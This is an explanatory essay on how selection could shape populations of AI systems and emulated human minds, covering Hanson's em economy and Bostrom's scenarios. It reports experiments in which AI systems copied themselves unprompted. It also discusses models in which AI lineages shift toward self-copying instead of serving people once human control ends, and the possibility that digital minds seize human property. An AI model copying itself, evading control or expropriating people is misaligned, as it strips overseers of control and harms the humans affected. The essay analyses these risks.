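# Evolutionary and Economic Selection Among Advanced AI Systems

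## How selection can push different populations to the same outcome

Selection changes the make-up of a population when some variants leave more copies, or gain more resources, than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it applies to anything that multiplies with variation. Firms expand or fail, programs spread or fall out of use, and AI developers run vast numbers of copies of some models and retire others. If many advanced AI systems compete for computing power, money and users, the ones that remain may become similar whatever their makers intended, because any heritable trait that helps a system multiply tends to become common.

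The economist Robin Hanson has written about this prospect since 1994, first for a society of copied human minds and then for a race to settle space. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Both writers' arguments rely heavily on selection, which has these effects only under certain conditions.

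### Variation, heredity and fitness

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements: individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* how minimal these requirements are. They don't involve DNA or species. Fitness here means the rate at which a variant multiplies or gains resources in a given environment, and heredity means the passing of traits from a system to its copies or successors.

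Selection can act on a chain of bakeries if its branches work differently, if each new branch takes over the methods of the branch that paid for it, and if the well-run branches pay for more new ones. It can also act on a free program that other programmers copy and alter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees of AI models, using data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. Many of these models have an identifiable parent because they were fine-tuned, or trained further from an existing model for a particular use. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own, and one of those had many more than the other.

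Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is a kind of heredity. But two siblings were on average more alike than a parent and its child, the reverse of what is expected in asexual organisms. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast changes in one direction, such as successive models dropping other languages and keeping English. They measured resemblance in the text describing each model, not in the trained network, so the family trees are weaker evidence about inherited behavior than about inherited labels, and every model in them exists because a developer decided to make it.

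### Breeders, markets and imitators

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who pick parents with a goal in mind, then turned to people who keep their favorite animals and alter the breed without meaning to, and finally to nature, where nobody picks. Lewontin's requirements hold in all three cases, but the fitness function, the rule that determines which variants multiply, differs. Aggression may help a wild dog, but it ruins a dog's chances of reproducing under a breeder who wants a family pet because, as Boudry and Friederich note, people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. If the same breeder wanted a fighting dog, aggression would improve those chances.

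The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish a breeder scenario for AI, in which people decide which systems to copy, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems spread without anyone deciding. Boudry adopts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and argues that AI is still well inside the breeder scenario. Harris, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), likewise expects people to decide, at least initially, which systems get computing power. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that any population of such copies has evolved outside human control.

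Market selection falls somewhere between breeding and natural selection. Customers choose deliberately, but none of them decides what the whole market will look like in ten years. In that respect, they are more like Darwin's careless animal-keepers than his breeders.

Imitation is a different process that people often mistake for selection. Suppose one airline in a hundred finds a better way of pricing seats. The method could become universal because the other ninety-nine go bankrupt, which is natural selection. An investor who owns all hundred could shut the ones that lack it, which is deliberate selection. Or the managers of the ninety-nine could copy the method within a year without any airline closing, which is imitation. Someone who saw only the end state could not tell which had happened. But imitation needs no failures or generations, and it depends on managers' guesses about why a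 rival succeeded, so they may copy a rich competitor's useless habits along with the useful ones. It also reduces the differences between lineages (a system together with all its copies and successors). Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as developers share improvements across lineages, since no lineage keeps an advantage to itself for long.

### Two variants and an attractor

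Take two variants of a program. One grows by 10% per cycle, the other by 11%, and the faster one starts as 1% of the population. Each cycle multiplies the ratio of fast to slow by 1.11/1.10, or about 1.0091. To get from 1% to 99%, the ratio has to go from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99. The number of cycles n therefore satisfies

(1.11 / 1.10)^n = 9,801, which gives n = ln 9,801 / ln(1.11 / 1.10) ≈ 1,016.

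The 1,016 cycles take less than three years if a cycle is a day, and about 25,000 years if it is a human generation of 25 years. The faster variant's share grows slowly at first, taking 78 cycles to reach 2% and about 508 to reach half. The variant's starting share matters far less than the size of its advantage. A variant that starts ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million, takes about 2,034 cycles to reach 99%, which is only twice as long. Cutting the advantage from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the original 1,016 cycles to roughly 10,000.

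Real growth rates jump about from one cycle to the next, but the logic survives. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages that multiply through deployment and compete for computing resources. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows, in the long run, at a rate equal to the difference between their average logarithmic growth rates. Luck adds fluctuations that grow more slowly than the trend. (The Price equation, which comes up again with self-designing AI, does similar bookkeeping for any number of variants.)

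In the example, the slower variant keeps growing by 10% per cycle but becomes a negligible share of the whole. Bostrom distinguishes this mild sense of being "outcompeted" from a harsher one, in which the losers run out of resources and die out, and he doubts that the mild version would stay mild. There is some arithmetic support for his doubt. A single copy growing by 10% per cycle would become about 10^42 copies after 1,016 cycles, which no environment can hold. Long before that, crowding would slow both variants, and if it slowed them equally, the slower one would begin to decline in number as well as in share.

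The faster variant ends up dominant whether it starts at one in a million, at 1% or at half. An outcome that a population approaches from many different starting points is called an attractor, and it allows two populations with different histories to end up alike. Lo and Zhao find an attractor in their model, where an AI type is "aligned" to the degree that it spends resources on serving people instead of copying itself. At first, people can restrict the types that do not serve them. Once the restrictions end, the population moves toward whichever degree of alignment gives the highest long-run growth, regardless of the mix of types that human control produced.

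### Five conditions

Selection pushes different populations to the same outcome only if five conditions hold. The prediction in every later case, from Hanson's copied workers to the safety commitments of AI companies, depends on all five.

1. The relevant variants exist. In the example, a faster variant that starts at 0% stays there. Lo and Zhao make the same point about their model: selection cannot produce the best-growing type if nothing introduces it.

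2. Copies and successors inherit the traits. A restaurant that thrives on its founder's charm can open a second branch, but the charm stays behind. Its success then changes nothing about restaurants in general.

3. The fitness difference persists. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that technology now changes so quickly that institutions suited to one level of it do not have time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. He takes this as a reason why choice and mimicry seem to shape the modern world more than selection does, and warns that the reprieve could end if technical change slows. The difference also has to hold across bad years as well as good ones. In one simulation by Lo and Zhao, shocks struck in 5% of generations and people rescued only the AI systems that had served them. The type that never served anyone grew fastest in calm periods and vanished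 at the first shock. Over time the type that served people half the time came out ahead.

4. Enough generations pass. Lo and Zhao followed three simulated populations after the end of human control. One human generation later (50 AI generations, by their assumption) the average aligned share was still at least 87% in all three, although it was heading for 48%, 38% and 20%. Getting close to those values typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. The authors do not offer their numbers as forecasts, but the lag itself is instructive: an inspector who arrived early would have reported that all was well.

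5. No authority overrides the result. A breeder can do so, and so can a government that bans the winning practice. Assadi names a world government (Bostrom's more general term is a singleton), strong coordination among states, and defenses so strong that a community can ignore its more competitive neighbors. An override can also wear out. Müller and his co-authors, in the account given by HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, note that animal breeding has made livestock easier to control, whereas AI developers breed for intelligence, which may make their systems harder to control.

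Fitness depends on the environment, so a population spread over several environments can have several winners. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* notes that bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, with some carrying on as before and others moving into animal guts. It also mentions the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when many early animal groups died out and the survivors founded today's major groups. Some biologists think different groups could have survived. If they are right, the outcome depended on early accidents and was not an attractor.

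### Why the fitter variant can be the worse one

The fact that selection favors an outcome does not make it good. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter than its victims, but nobody would call that an improvement. He also points out that a man today who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Hardly any men want to live that way, because human desires evolved in an environment where sex and parental love were enough to produce children. On this view, humanity is some distance from the attractor of its present environment, and people would lose much of what they enjoy if humanity reached it.

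The rise of farming may be the largest historical case. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Jared Diamond has called the change humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Assadi presents this history as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and it shows how a way of life can spread while most of the people who live it are worse off.

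Fitness and value diverge only when pursuing something valuable hurts a competitor more than it helps. Scientific American describes two hypothetical future states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state spends lavishly on its citizens' pleasures, while the other spends on resources and technology and grows stronger. The argument depends on the assumption that people contribute little. If healthy and contented citizens also did the work and invented the technology, the generous state might well be the stronger one.

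### Copying without childhood

Selection would work much faster among digital minds. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. An upload (a human mind running as software) or an AI could, as Bostrom puts it, reproduce almost instantaneously, and the copy would already be an adult. He suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. Hardware and electricity would still limit growth, but generations that short would shrink the example's 25,000 years to something closer to three years.

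Accidental variation would nearly disappear with digital copying. Raw DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair lower the rate in complex cells to one in ten billion or less, according to figures that Boudry and Friederich quote. Engineers can reduce errors further, because error-correcting codes catch faults in transmission and a computer can compare a copy with its original several times before anyone runs it. Digital reproduction therefore makes heredity almost perfect but threatens the supply of new variants, without which selection soon has no differences to act on.

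New variants would have to come from sources other than copying errors. Bostrom suggests that uploads could combine mental modules from different minds, install new abilities, or change through experience and pick up new ideas. Unlike an animal, whose learning does not enter its genes, a trained model can pass on everything it has learned. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), discusses this inheritance of learned improvements alongside ordinary selection among existing models and a process in which AI agents direct the search for better versions. A designer who understands the environment might reach in one step a form that blind variation would take thousands of generations to find. The count of 1,016 cycles covers only the spread of a variant that already exists, so it is not a minimum for how long such a population would take to change.

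Exact copying might also work against change. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve very complex values indefinitely, and that people could reset a system to an earlier state if its goals had drifted. A civilization that handed its important decisions to such systems might keep its values far longer than any human society has, provided that no faster-growing rival could replace it.

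## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the guess that designing an intelligent program from scratch may be so hard that engineers will have computers as powerful as a human brain long before they know how to write one. They might still learn to model single brain cells well enough to predict how each responds to its inputs. If they then scanned a person's brain, recorded its cells and connections, and ran the whole model on a computer, the model would behave as that person did. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

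Hanson called a copied human mind an upload, and later an em, the term he uses in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of ems. An em of a contract lawyer knows contract law and has that lawyer's habits and ambitions. The economic argument requires only that the em works as the lawyer did and that the em or its owner can have it copied, whether or not it feels anything, which some people will doubt.

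### From cheap copies to low wages

For the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than the human population, so wages have risen. Hanson thinks evolution would eventually favor people who want very large families. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. But he thinks this selection takes many generations and the economy changes faster. Ems would remove the delay because their copies start out as trained adults. Their number could grow as fast as factories built computers for them, as long as someone paid for the computers.

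Hanson imagines a contract lawyer, already an em, who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with only her skills and memories. She might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. She and her copies would keep agreeing to be copied as long as wages stayed above her minimum.

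Each additional lawyer lowers the wage slightly, until it nears the lowest wage at which any capable em lawyer is still willing to make copies. By then there are more lawyers in total, but many who wanted higher pay have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one woman. Investors could lend copies the money to retrain for trades that no em has learned yet.

An em cannot work for less than its subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of its computer, electricity, cooling and space. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of that level by the time 1,000 people have become competing ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. In a review, Bayesian Investor (2016) asks whether em wages would end up 50% or 1% above subsistence, and takes Hanson to be hinting at the higher figure. Either figure is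 consistent with Hanson's factor of four.

Higher pay for talent would mostly disappear too. In a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson points out that copying makes the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others. Employers today hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more, so in the em economy they would hire relatively more lawyers.

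Wages would fall even if all the workers were identical and equally willing to copy themselves, but selection determines how far. Hanson grants that few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed as they are, the fall would stop early. But only ems who accept low pay multiply, and every copy inherits its original's attitude exactly. The population therefore shifts toward copies of the few people willing to work for the least, until only the cost of hardware keeps wages from falling further. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, since they are the best credit risks, although no investor would be trying to change what ems value.

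### Why most people's refusal changes little

Most people would probably turn down the lawyer's offer. Refusing keeps their own lineages small, but the wage depends on the people who accept. If there is work for a million em lawyers, one willing lawyer can fill every post after 20 doublings, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A hundred willing lawyers need a little over 13. If 99 of the hundred refuse, they delay filling the posts by fewer than seven doublings, or about seven months if the number of copies doubles monthly.

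A single willing lawyer would be too few to bring fees down, because if her copies were the only em lawyers, she could limit their number and keep fees high. Hanson therefore specifies in a footnote that there must be enough willing ems that they cannot effectively conspire to hold wages up. The willing people must also be good at the work, because a hundred incompetent lawyers charging low fees would not reduce what a good lawyer could charge.

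All the copies of one original form a clan, which might try to stop its members from undercutting each other's wages. In a discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader took him to be relying on contracts within the clan. The reader objected that someone would have to enforce the contracts, and that many copies would work for less if they would otherwise not exist. Even if a clan could control its own members' wages, hundreds of other clans could do the same work. A wage agreement would have to hold among all of them, and any clan that broke it would get more of the jobs.

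### The wage fall in figures

In another footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson suggests a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labor and capital. The exponents and dollar amounts here are only illustrative:

Y = A × K^(1/2) × L^(1/2)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and K is capital such as machines and buildings, leaving aside the computers that the ems run on. Capital's share of income is one half. Competitive employers pay each worker what one more worker adds to output:

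w = ½ × A × (K / L)^(1/2)

If technology and capital stay fixed, the wage w is inversely proportional to the square root of the workforce. Doubling the workforce cuts the wage by about 29%, and quadrupling it halves the wage.

| Workforce, compared with the start | Doublings | Hourly wage | Income from each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $30 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | $15 | 2 times |
| 56 | 5.8 | $4 | 7.5 times |
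| 900 | 9.8 | $1 | 30 times |

If an em's hardware costs $1 an hour, the $4 row is the upper end of Hanson's factor of four. The result depends heavily on the capital share. With a share of one third, the fall from $30 to $1 takes 27,000 times as many workers, or nearly 15 doublings. Hanson also expects wages' share of world income to rise, but this formula keeps it at one half. If it rose because employers could easily replace machines with cheap ems, each new worker would lower the wage less, so the fall would take more copies.

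In practice, capital would grow too. The wage depends on the ratio of capital to workers. If the workforce doubles every month and capital doubles every two months, the number of workers per unit of capital doubles every two months. The wage then takes just under 20 months to reach $1, instead of just under ten with fixed capital. By that time there are 810,000 times as many workers as at the start. If capital also doubled every month, the wage would stay at $30.

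Investors probably wouldn't let that continue. An em that earns $30 an hour on a computer renting for $1 can pay back a loan far faster than a new warehouse can, so money would flow into computers for more ems until wages had fallen nearly to the computer's rent. Better technology raises wages in the meantime, but cheaper computers also lower the level to which wages can fall. In a January 2025 Epoch AI article about human wages in a world with human-level AI, Matthew Barnett expects technical progress to slow in the long run, leaving land and energy, which investment cannot expand, as the main constraints. Growth in capital and technology therefore postpones the fall in wages for as long as it outpaces the building of ems. It has outpaced human population growth for centuries because people take so long to raise.

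### What kind of worker is left

Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection will favor ems whose lineages earn the highest long-run return on their spending, whether on copies, training or rest. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a smaller share of wealth and population. Lineages that make copies for the joy of it grow at first but shrink later, because the copies cannot earn enough to support themselves. The survivors are therefore not as poor as they could be. They still take leisure, but only when it improves their work enough to cover its cost.

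Ems also come to see death differently. Suppose a copy could take on a venture that will probably fail, leaving it without money or a computer to run on, but might earn a great deal. An em who sees that eviction as death declines, while one who sees it as losing only the experiences since the last copying, much like forgetting a party after drinking too much, accepts. If such ventures are profitable on average, the second em's lineage grows faster. In Hanson's book, this attitude supports the use of "spurs", copies made at the start of a workday that end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three and do most of the work, often in tasks that last an hour of the em's own time.

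Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans of copies, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Each clan would go by one name, such as "John", and would handle its members' finances, legal liability and wage bargaining. A clan whose copies were devoted enough to sacrifice themselves for it would be a superorganism. He also predicts many other traits, some better supported than others.

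| Trait | Does it follow from selection? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to copy, but only when it pays | Yes | Copies must be responsible for their own costs |
| Little fear of deletion | Yes | Short-lived copies must be cheaper for some work |
| About 12 hours of work per subjective day | Mostly | Longer hours must not ruin the quality of the work |
| Few clans do most of the work | Mostly | The best workers must be good at many jobs; the figure of 1,000 is Hanson's estimate |
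| Married, religious, early-rising | Weakly | Traits of productive people today must still help ems |
| A subjective age of 50 or more | Partly | Skill must peak late, before minds become inflexible |
| Clans that act as financial and legal units | No | Copies must trust each other, and the law must allow it |
| Pleasant virtual surroundings | No | Virtual reality must be cheap |
| Recognizably human minds | No | Brains must remain too complex to redesign |

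The marriage and religion predictions are the easiest to doubt. Hanson expects these traits because they go with productivity, but marriage might help today's workers for reasons that disappear when an employer can delete a worker at the end of the day. Caplan, at Econlib (2016), thinks employers would choose the most robot-like humans to copy, and that it is silly to discuss the love lives of ems. He and Hanson disagree about the fitness function, meaning what em employers would reward, which can't be resolved by appealing to selection alone. Hanson does not claim much certainty about the details. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, cites his estimate that the chance of a completely accurate forecast is below one in a thousand.

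### Owners and everyone else

The last column of the wage table matters as much to human beings as the wages do. Suppose a woman works 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour and receives $5,000 a year from shares. Once the wage has fallen to $1 and income from capital has risen thirtyfold, she earns $2,000 from her job and $150,000 from her shares. A neighbor with the same job and no shares goes from $60,000 a year to $2,000. That is enough for an em, whose computer costs no more than that, but not enough for a human being to live on in most countries.

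Hanson argued in 1994 that an em economy could make almost everyone better off, provided that ordinary people owned a varied set of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems. He suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax ems and copies and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. In his 2016 book, humans can no longer earn wages and own a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth, but their total wealth rises fast. Caplan reports at Econlib that he and Hanson came to agree at least that humans would go on consuming far more than they need to subsist, while intelligent machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist.

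On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes helping people without assets by splitting a share in a global investment fund into two certificates. One becomes the full share if automation takes most jobs before a certain date, for instance if labor force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other becomes the full share if that does not happen. Since exactly one will pay out, their prices should add up to the price of the share. Workers would buy the jobs-lost certificates, and investors who thought mass automation unlikely would buy the other kind.

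Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000-a-year job against a 1% annual risk of losing it at about $300 a year. At fair odds, that premium buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. The payment could support someone for life if it were invested and grew as fast as Hanson expects an em economy to grow, doubling every few weeks. In a slower transition, workers would need many times as much cover, and those with the fewest resources would have the most trouble paying for it.

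### Property and bans

Humans can live off their investments only if the ems don't take them. Hanson compares the risk of an em revolt to the risk that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. Short people could probably do it, but they have tall friends, and each of them knows that once such killing starts, another group may be next. In the book, he also compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill even though they could.

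The comparison works best when the groups are mixed. Hanson observed in 1994 that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and urged people to let ems live, work and trade among them. Yet the humans in his book live at the margins of em society, and the typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as they do, which would make friendship difficult. When readers on Overcoming Bias raised a related point about digital minds in general, Hanson answered that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. A critic replied that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers could not reach or did not want, and asked why digital minds would treat humans like farmers instead of like animals on valuable land. Another doubted that any kindness the first generation learned from people would survive ten generations of hard selection. Hanson's best argument is that ems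 would need secure property for dealings among themselves, and that robbing one class of owners would put the others at risk. That need gives humans some protection, but less as their share of the economy shrinks and ems find it easier to exclude them.

Governments could try to prevent all this by limiting copies. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop ems anyway, and that people might copy in secret even under a world government. In *The Age of Em*, he accepts that strong global coordination could stop the fall in wages, but says it would require intensive surveillance, which is hard to manage.

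The argument about secret copying is less convincing than the argument about rival countries. A few hidden ems would not change anyone's wages, and a workforce hundreds of times the present size would need computers, power stations and cooling that inspectors could hardly miss. Hanson describes em cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume. But if a country allowed copying and its economy doubled every month, that economy would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Countries with a ban would then have to quickly enforce it abroad or abandon it. Hanson adds that delay would make matters worse, because computers would be cheaper and faster when ems arrived. The change would then be more sudden, and billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job.

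### Whether poor ems would live badly

Bostrom uses the same population argument and fears that competition would leave little worth having, but Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor only in that their wages would barely cover their upkeep. Most humans before the industrial era and almost all animals have also lived at subsistence. Ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, exhaustion or dirt, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. Hanson also expects little slavery, because an owner profits from the gap between what a slave produces and what it costs to keep, and at subsistence wages that gap is close to zero. This removes the commercial motive for slavery but would not protect ems from sadists, and in 1994 Hanson was already worried about thieves who copy an em and torture the copies into working.

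He also relies on the ems' own judgment. A lawyer who chooses many poorer copies over one richer self shows what she prefers, just as parents do when they choose children over an expensive retirement. Her choice is reasonable evidence about the first few copies, but such evidence weakens as selection proceeds. Selection favors the ems who consent most easily, and an em who would accept almost any life gets copied whether its life is good or not. By the time wages have reached the floor, nearly every worker descends from someone with an unusually low standard for a life worth living. Some of these workers may simply have cheerful temperaments, and Hanson is right about them, but an observer could no longer identify them by their willingness to work.

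A reader in the same discussion on Overcoming Bias asked why anyone should want a subsistence world if a culture under less pressure might offer better lives. The reply was that nobody knows how to keep a culture only slightly maladaptive, and that without selection it will drift further. Someone could accept this argument about whether a culture can last and still think that lives in the more durable culture would be worse.

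### AI systems that are not emulations

Hanson assumed in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In a talk about the book, he said that AI researchers with at least 20 years in their fields typically told him they had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in that time, which implied another two to four centuries. Language models have since advanced much faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's talk *The Age of EM* (2026) returned to the scenario, but on his blog he now tends to treat ems and other human-level AI as interchangeable for this argument.

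Hanson's *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, repeats his 1994 argument with AI in place of uploads. Wealth per person has risen because people have found ways to increase wealth faster than population. Factories could increase the number of AI systems very fast, so once AI can do almost all human work, human wages should fall to the subsistence level of AI, which is well below that of people. He thinks this would have happened eventually without AI, and that AI only makes it happen sooner. Barnett, at Epoch AI, estimates that the chance of human wages falling below human subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Like Hanson, he distinguishes wages from welfare, since people may have other income.

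The condition "almost all human work" is harder for AI to meet than for ems. A good emulation of a lawyer can do whatever the lawyer could do, including parts of the job that nobody has written down. An AI system may draft contracts very well and still need a person to deal with the client. As long as some necessary tasks require people, wages for those tasks can stay high or even rise.

Copying an AI system also requires no consent. Hanson's lawyer had to decide whether a copy's life would be worth living, and her minimum income slowed the fall in wages until selection lowered that minimum. The owner of an AI model only has to expect a profit. A reader on Overcoming Bias described an AI system's adaptation to capitalism as making money for its owner and so running on more computers. The price of the system's work can fall toward the cost of computing immediately, provided that several developers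 offer similar systems and do not collude. A company with the only capable model could charge nearly as much as the human workers it replaced, and its price would stay high because, like a lone em lawyer, it would have no competitors.

Hanson welcomes the prospect of selection among digital minds. He believes that modern culture has drifted into dysfunction because it faces too little selection, and that human-level AI or ems, multiplying freely in a competitive economy, could restart healthy cultural evolution. He sees strict control to keep them servile as similar to slavery. His critics answer that our biological descendants will have human emotions, however strange their customs, while AI systems need not. Ems and AI systems differ most on this point, because ems would begin as particular people, and Hanson expects the brain's complexity to protect most of their human capacities from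 redesign. Engineers can retrain an AI system from one version to the next, and competition gives them no reason to keep traits that do not help it earn money.

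## Bostrom's scenarios of outsourced minds and joyless work

Hanson's ems keep most of their human feelings. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how competition could gradually remove whatever makes life worth living, without any war or plague.

In the essay, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we have good reason to expect evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, to keep leading somewhere desirable. Panglossians base this expectation on the past record. Evolution turned simple cells into creatures with language and reason, and culture and technology then gave them longer lives and more knowledge.

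### Why past success is weak evidence

Bostrom first replies that the success may have been luck. If life arose on a million planets and died out on 99.9% of them before intelligent observers evolved, there would still be observers on the other thousand, and all of them would look back on an unbroken progression from cells to civilization. They would see the same history if life nearly always succeeded, so a successful past doesn't show that success was likely.

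Some philosophers disagree because they think a theory gains credibility if it implies more observers, and the optimistic theory implies about a thousand times as many. The reply also explains only what had to happen before anyone could look back on the past. People could already do that in the year 1300, and their descendants could have done it without printing, vaccines or rising incomes. The last few centuries may have been lucky too, but the need for observers doesn't explain that luck.

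Bostrom's second reply is that even if intelligent life was bound to appear, the trend could still reverse, because selection favors whatever multiplies in the current environment, and environments change. He offers two scenarios as illustrations and says he is not claiming either will happen. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to such outcomes by default, and he wants readers to be agnostic rather than share the Panglossian's confidence.

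### Handing over a mind piece by piece

The first scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners, so they spread. An upload soon finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module for its accounts than to maintain its own ability. Next it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it rents an executive module that scans its goals and runs its life accordingly.

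Some uploads would rather do these things for themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads are less efficient than their rivals, so they lose out over time. At each step, those who outsource a little more of their minds have slightly lower costs, and the population shifts toward them. Eventually there may be no one left for the modules to serve, even if nobody wanted that result.

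The society that remains could be far more intelligent than anything alive today, but Bostrom thinks it would, in a sense, be uninhabited. Most people value companies and governments only for what they do for human beings, and a surgeon who removes diseased brain tissue does not wrong the tissue. If only modules and vast colonies of modules remain, and none of them feels anything, their wealth benefits nobody. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

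Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarizes the book's version as a civilization that keeps growing while it optimizes away human consciousness. Bostrom called this a "Disneyland with no children", a working amusement park with nobody there to enjoy the rides.

### Whether outsourcing would go that far

Renting a module makes sense only if the fee plus the cost of using the module is less than the upload would spend doing the task itself. Say an upload can do its accounts for $1 of computing time, and a specialist module charges 20 cents. If explaining the accounts and checking the results costs another 50 cents, renting saves 30 cents. If explaining and checking costs 90 cents, the upload should do its own accounts. The economist Ronald Coase used similar reasoning in 1937 to explain why companies exist when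 their owners could buy every task separately on the market. Bostrom cites Coase as background to the scenario.

Bostrom accepts that mental modules might be hard to coordinate. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no reason to be confident of this. Human abilities come bundled in one skull, and evolution had no way to copy a single part or connect it to another brain at high speed. Engineers working with software could do both, so the best arrangement might look nothing like a human mind. Hanson's human-like workers and Bostrom's mindless ones therefore depend on different assumptions about how hard it is to separate a brain into parts that still work.

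Complete outsourcing would leave a world without conscious inhabitants only if unconscious modules can do all the work. A pocket calculator is good at arithmetic and presumably feels nothing. Companies don't show that general competence is possible without consciousness, because they have conscious people inside them, even though they can do things that no employee could do alone and most people assume they have no feelings of their own. If every system that plans and adapts well enough is conscious, an executive module would be conscious too, and the outsourced world would still have inhabitants, though strange ones.

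If consciousness depends on how the parts of a human brain are connected, dividing the brain into modules might end consciousness. Selection would not prevent this, because consciousness is selected for or against only through its effects on cost and performance. Customers might not notice the loss, since modules copied from human minds could keep talking about feelings they no longer had.

### Nothing but work

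Bostrom's second scenario avoids the puzzle about consciousness because the workers are conscious. But competition has eliminated the things people now do for their own sake, such as dancing, philosophy, friendship and raising children. The fittest way to live might be nonstop drudgery aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

These workers need not be exhausted or even unhappy. Hanson's ems rest whenever rest makes them more productive overall, and a worker who likes drudgery may well outperform one who hates it. Hanson might count such a worker's life as good. Bostrom thinks a world without play, love or art would have lost most of what gives life value, even if its inhabitants were conscious.

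Bostrom takes the scenario seriously because, as his sperm-bank example shows, human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. If technology and society stopped changing, he expects that people would gradually evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control, unless beliefs that favor large families spread first. He cites research in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. This shows that people pursue something they value even when they have considerably fewer children as a result, not that genes for studying are dying out. Selection would act against such choices much sooner among minds that can copy themselves instantly.

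This can't be the whole explanation of play, because people also danced and joked in the Pleistocene, when their desires suited their surroundings much better. Biologists explain some apparently useless behavior as a way to advertise qualities that others cannot see directly. Only a fit peacock can bear the burden of a long tail, so peahens can trust the tail as a sign of fitness. If dancing demonstrates health and joking demonstrates a quick mind, then play is useful and might survive fierce competition.

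Bostrom doubts that it would. Many displays in nature attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. Uploads may also have easier ways to prove their worth. A professional lender relies more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on the applicant's Rolex. Similarly, an auditor might inspect an upload directly and certify its abilities. The certificate would be hard to fake, as any reliable signal must be, but an honest upload could get one without spending years on poetry. The displays that survive might also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

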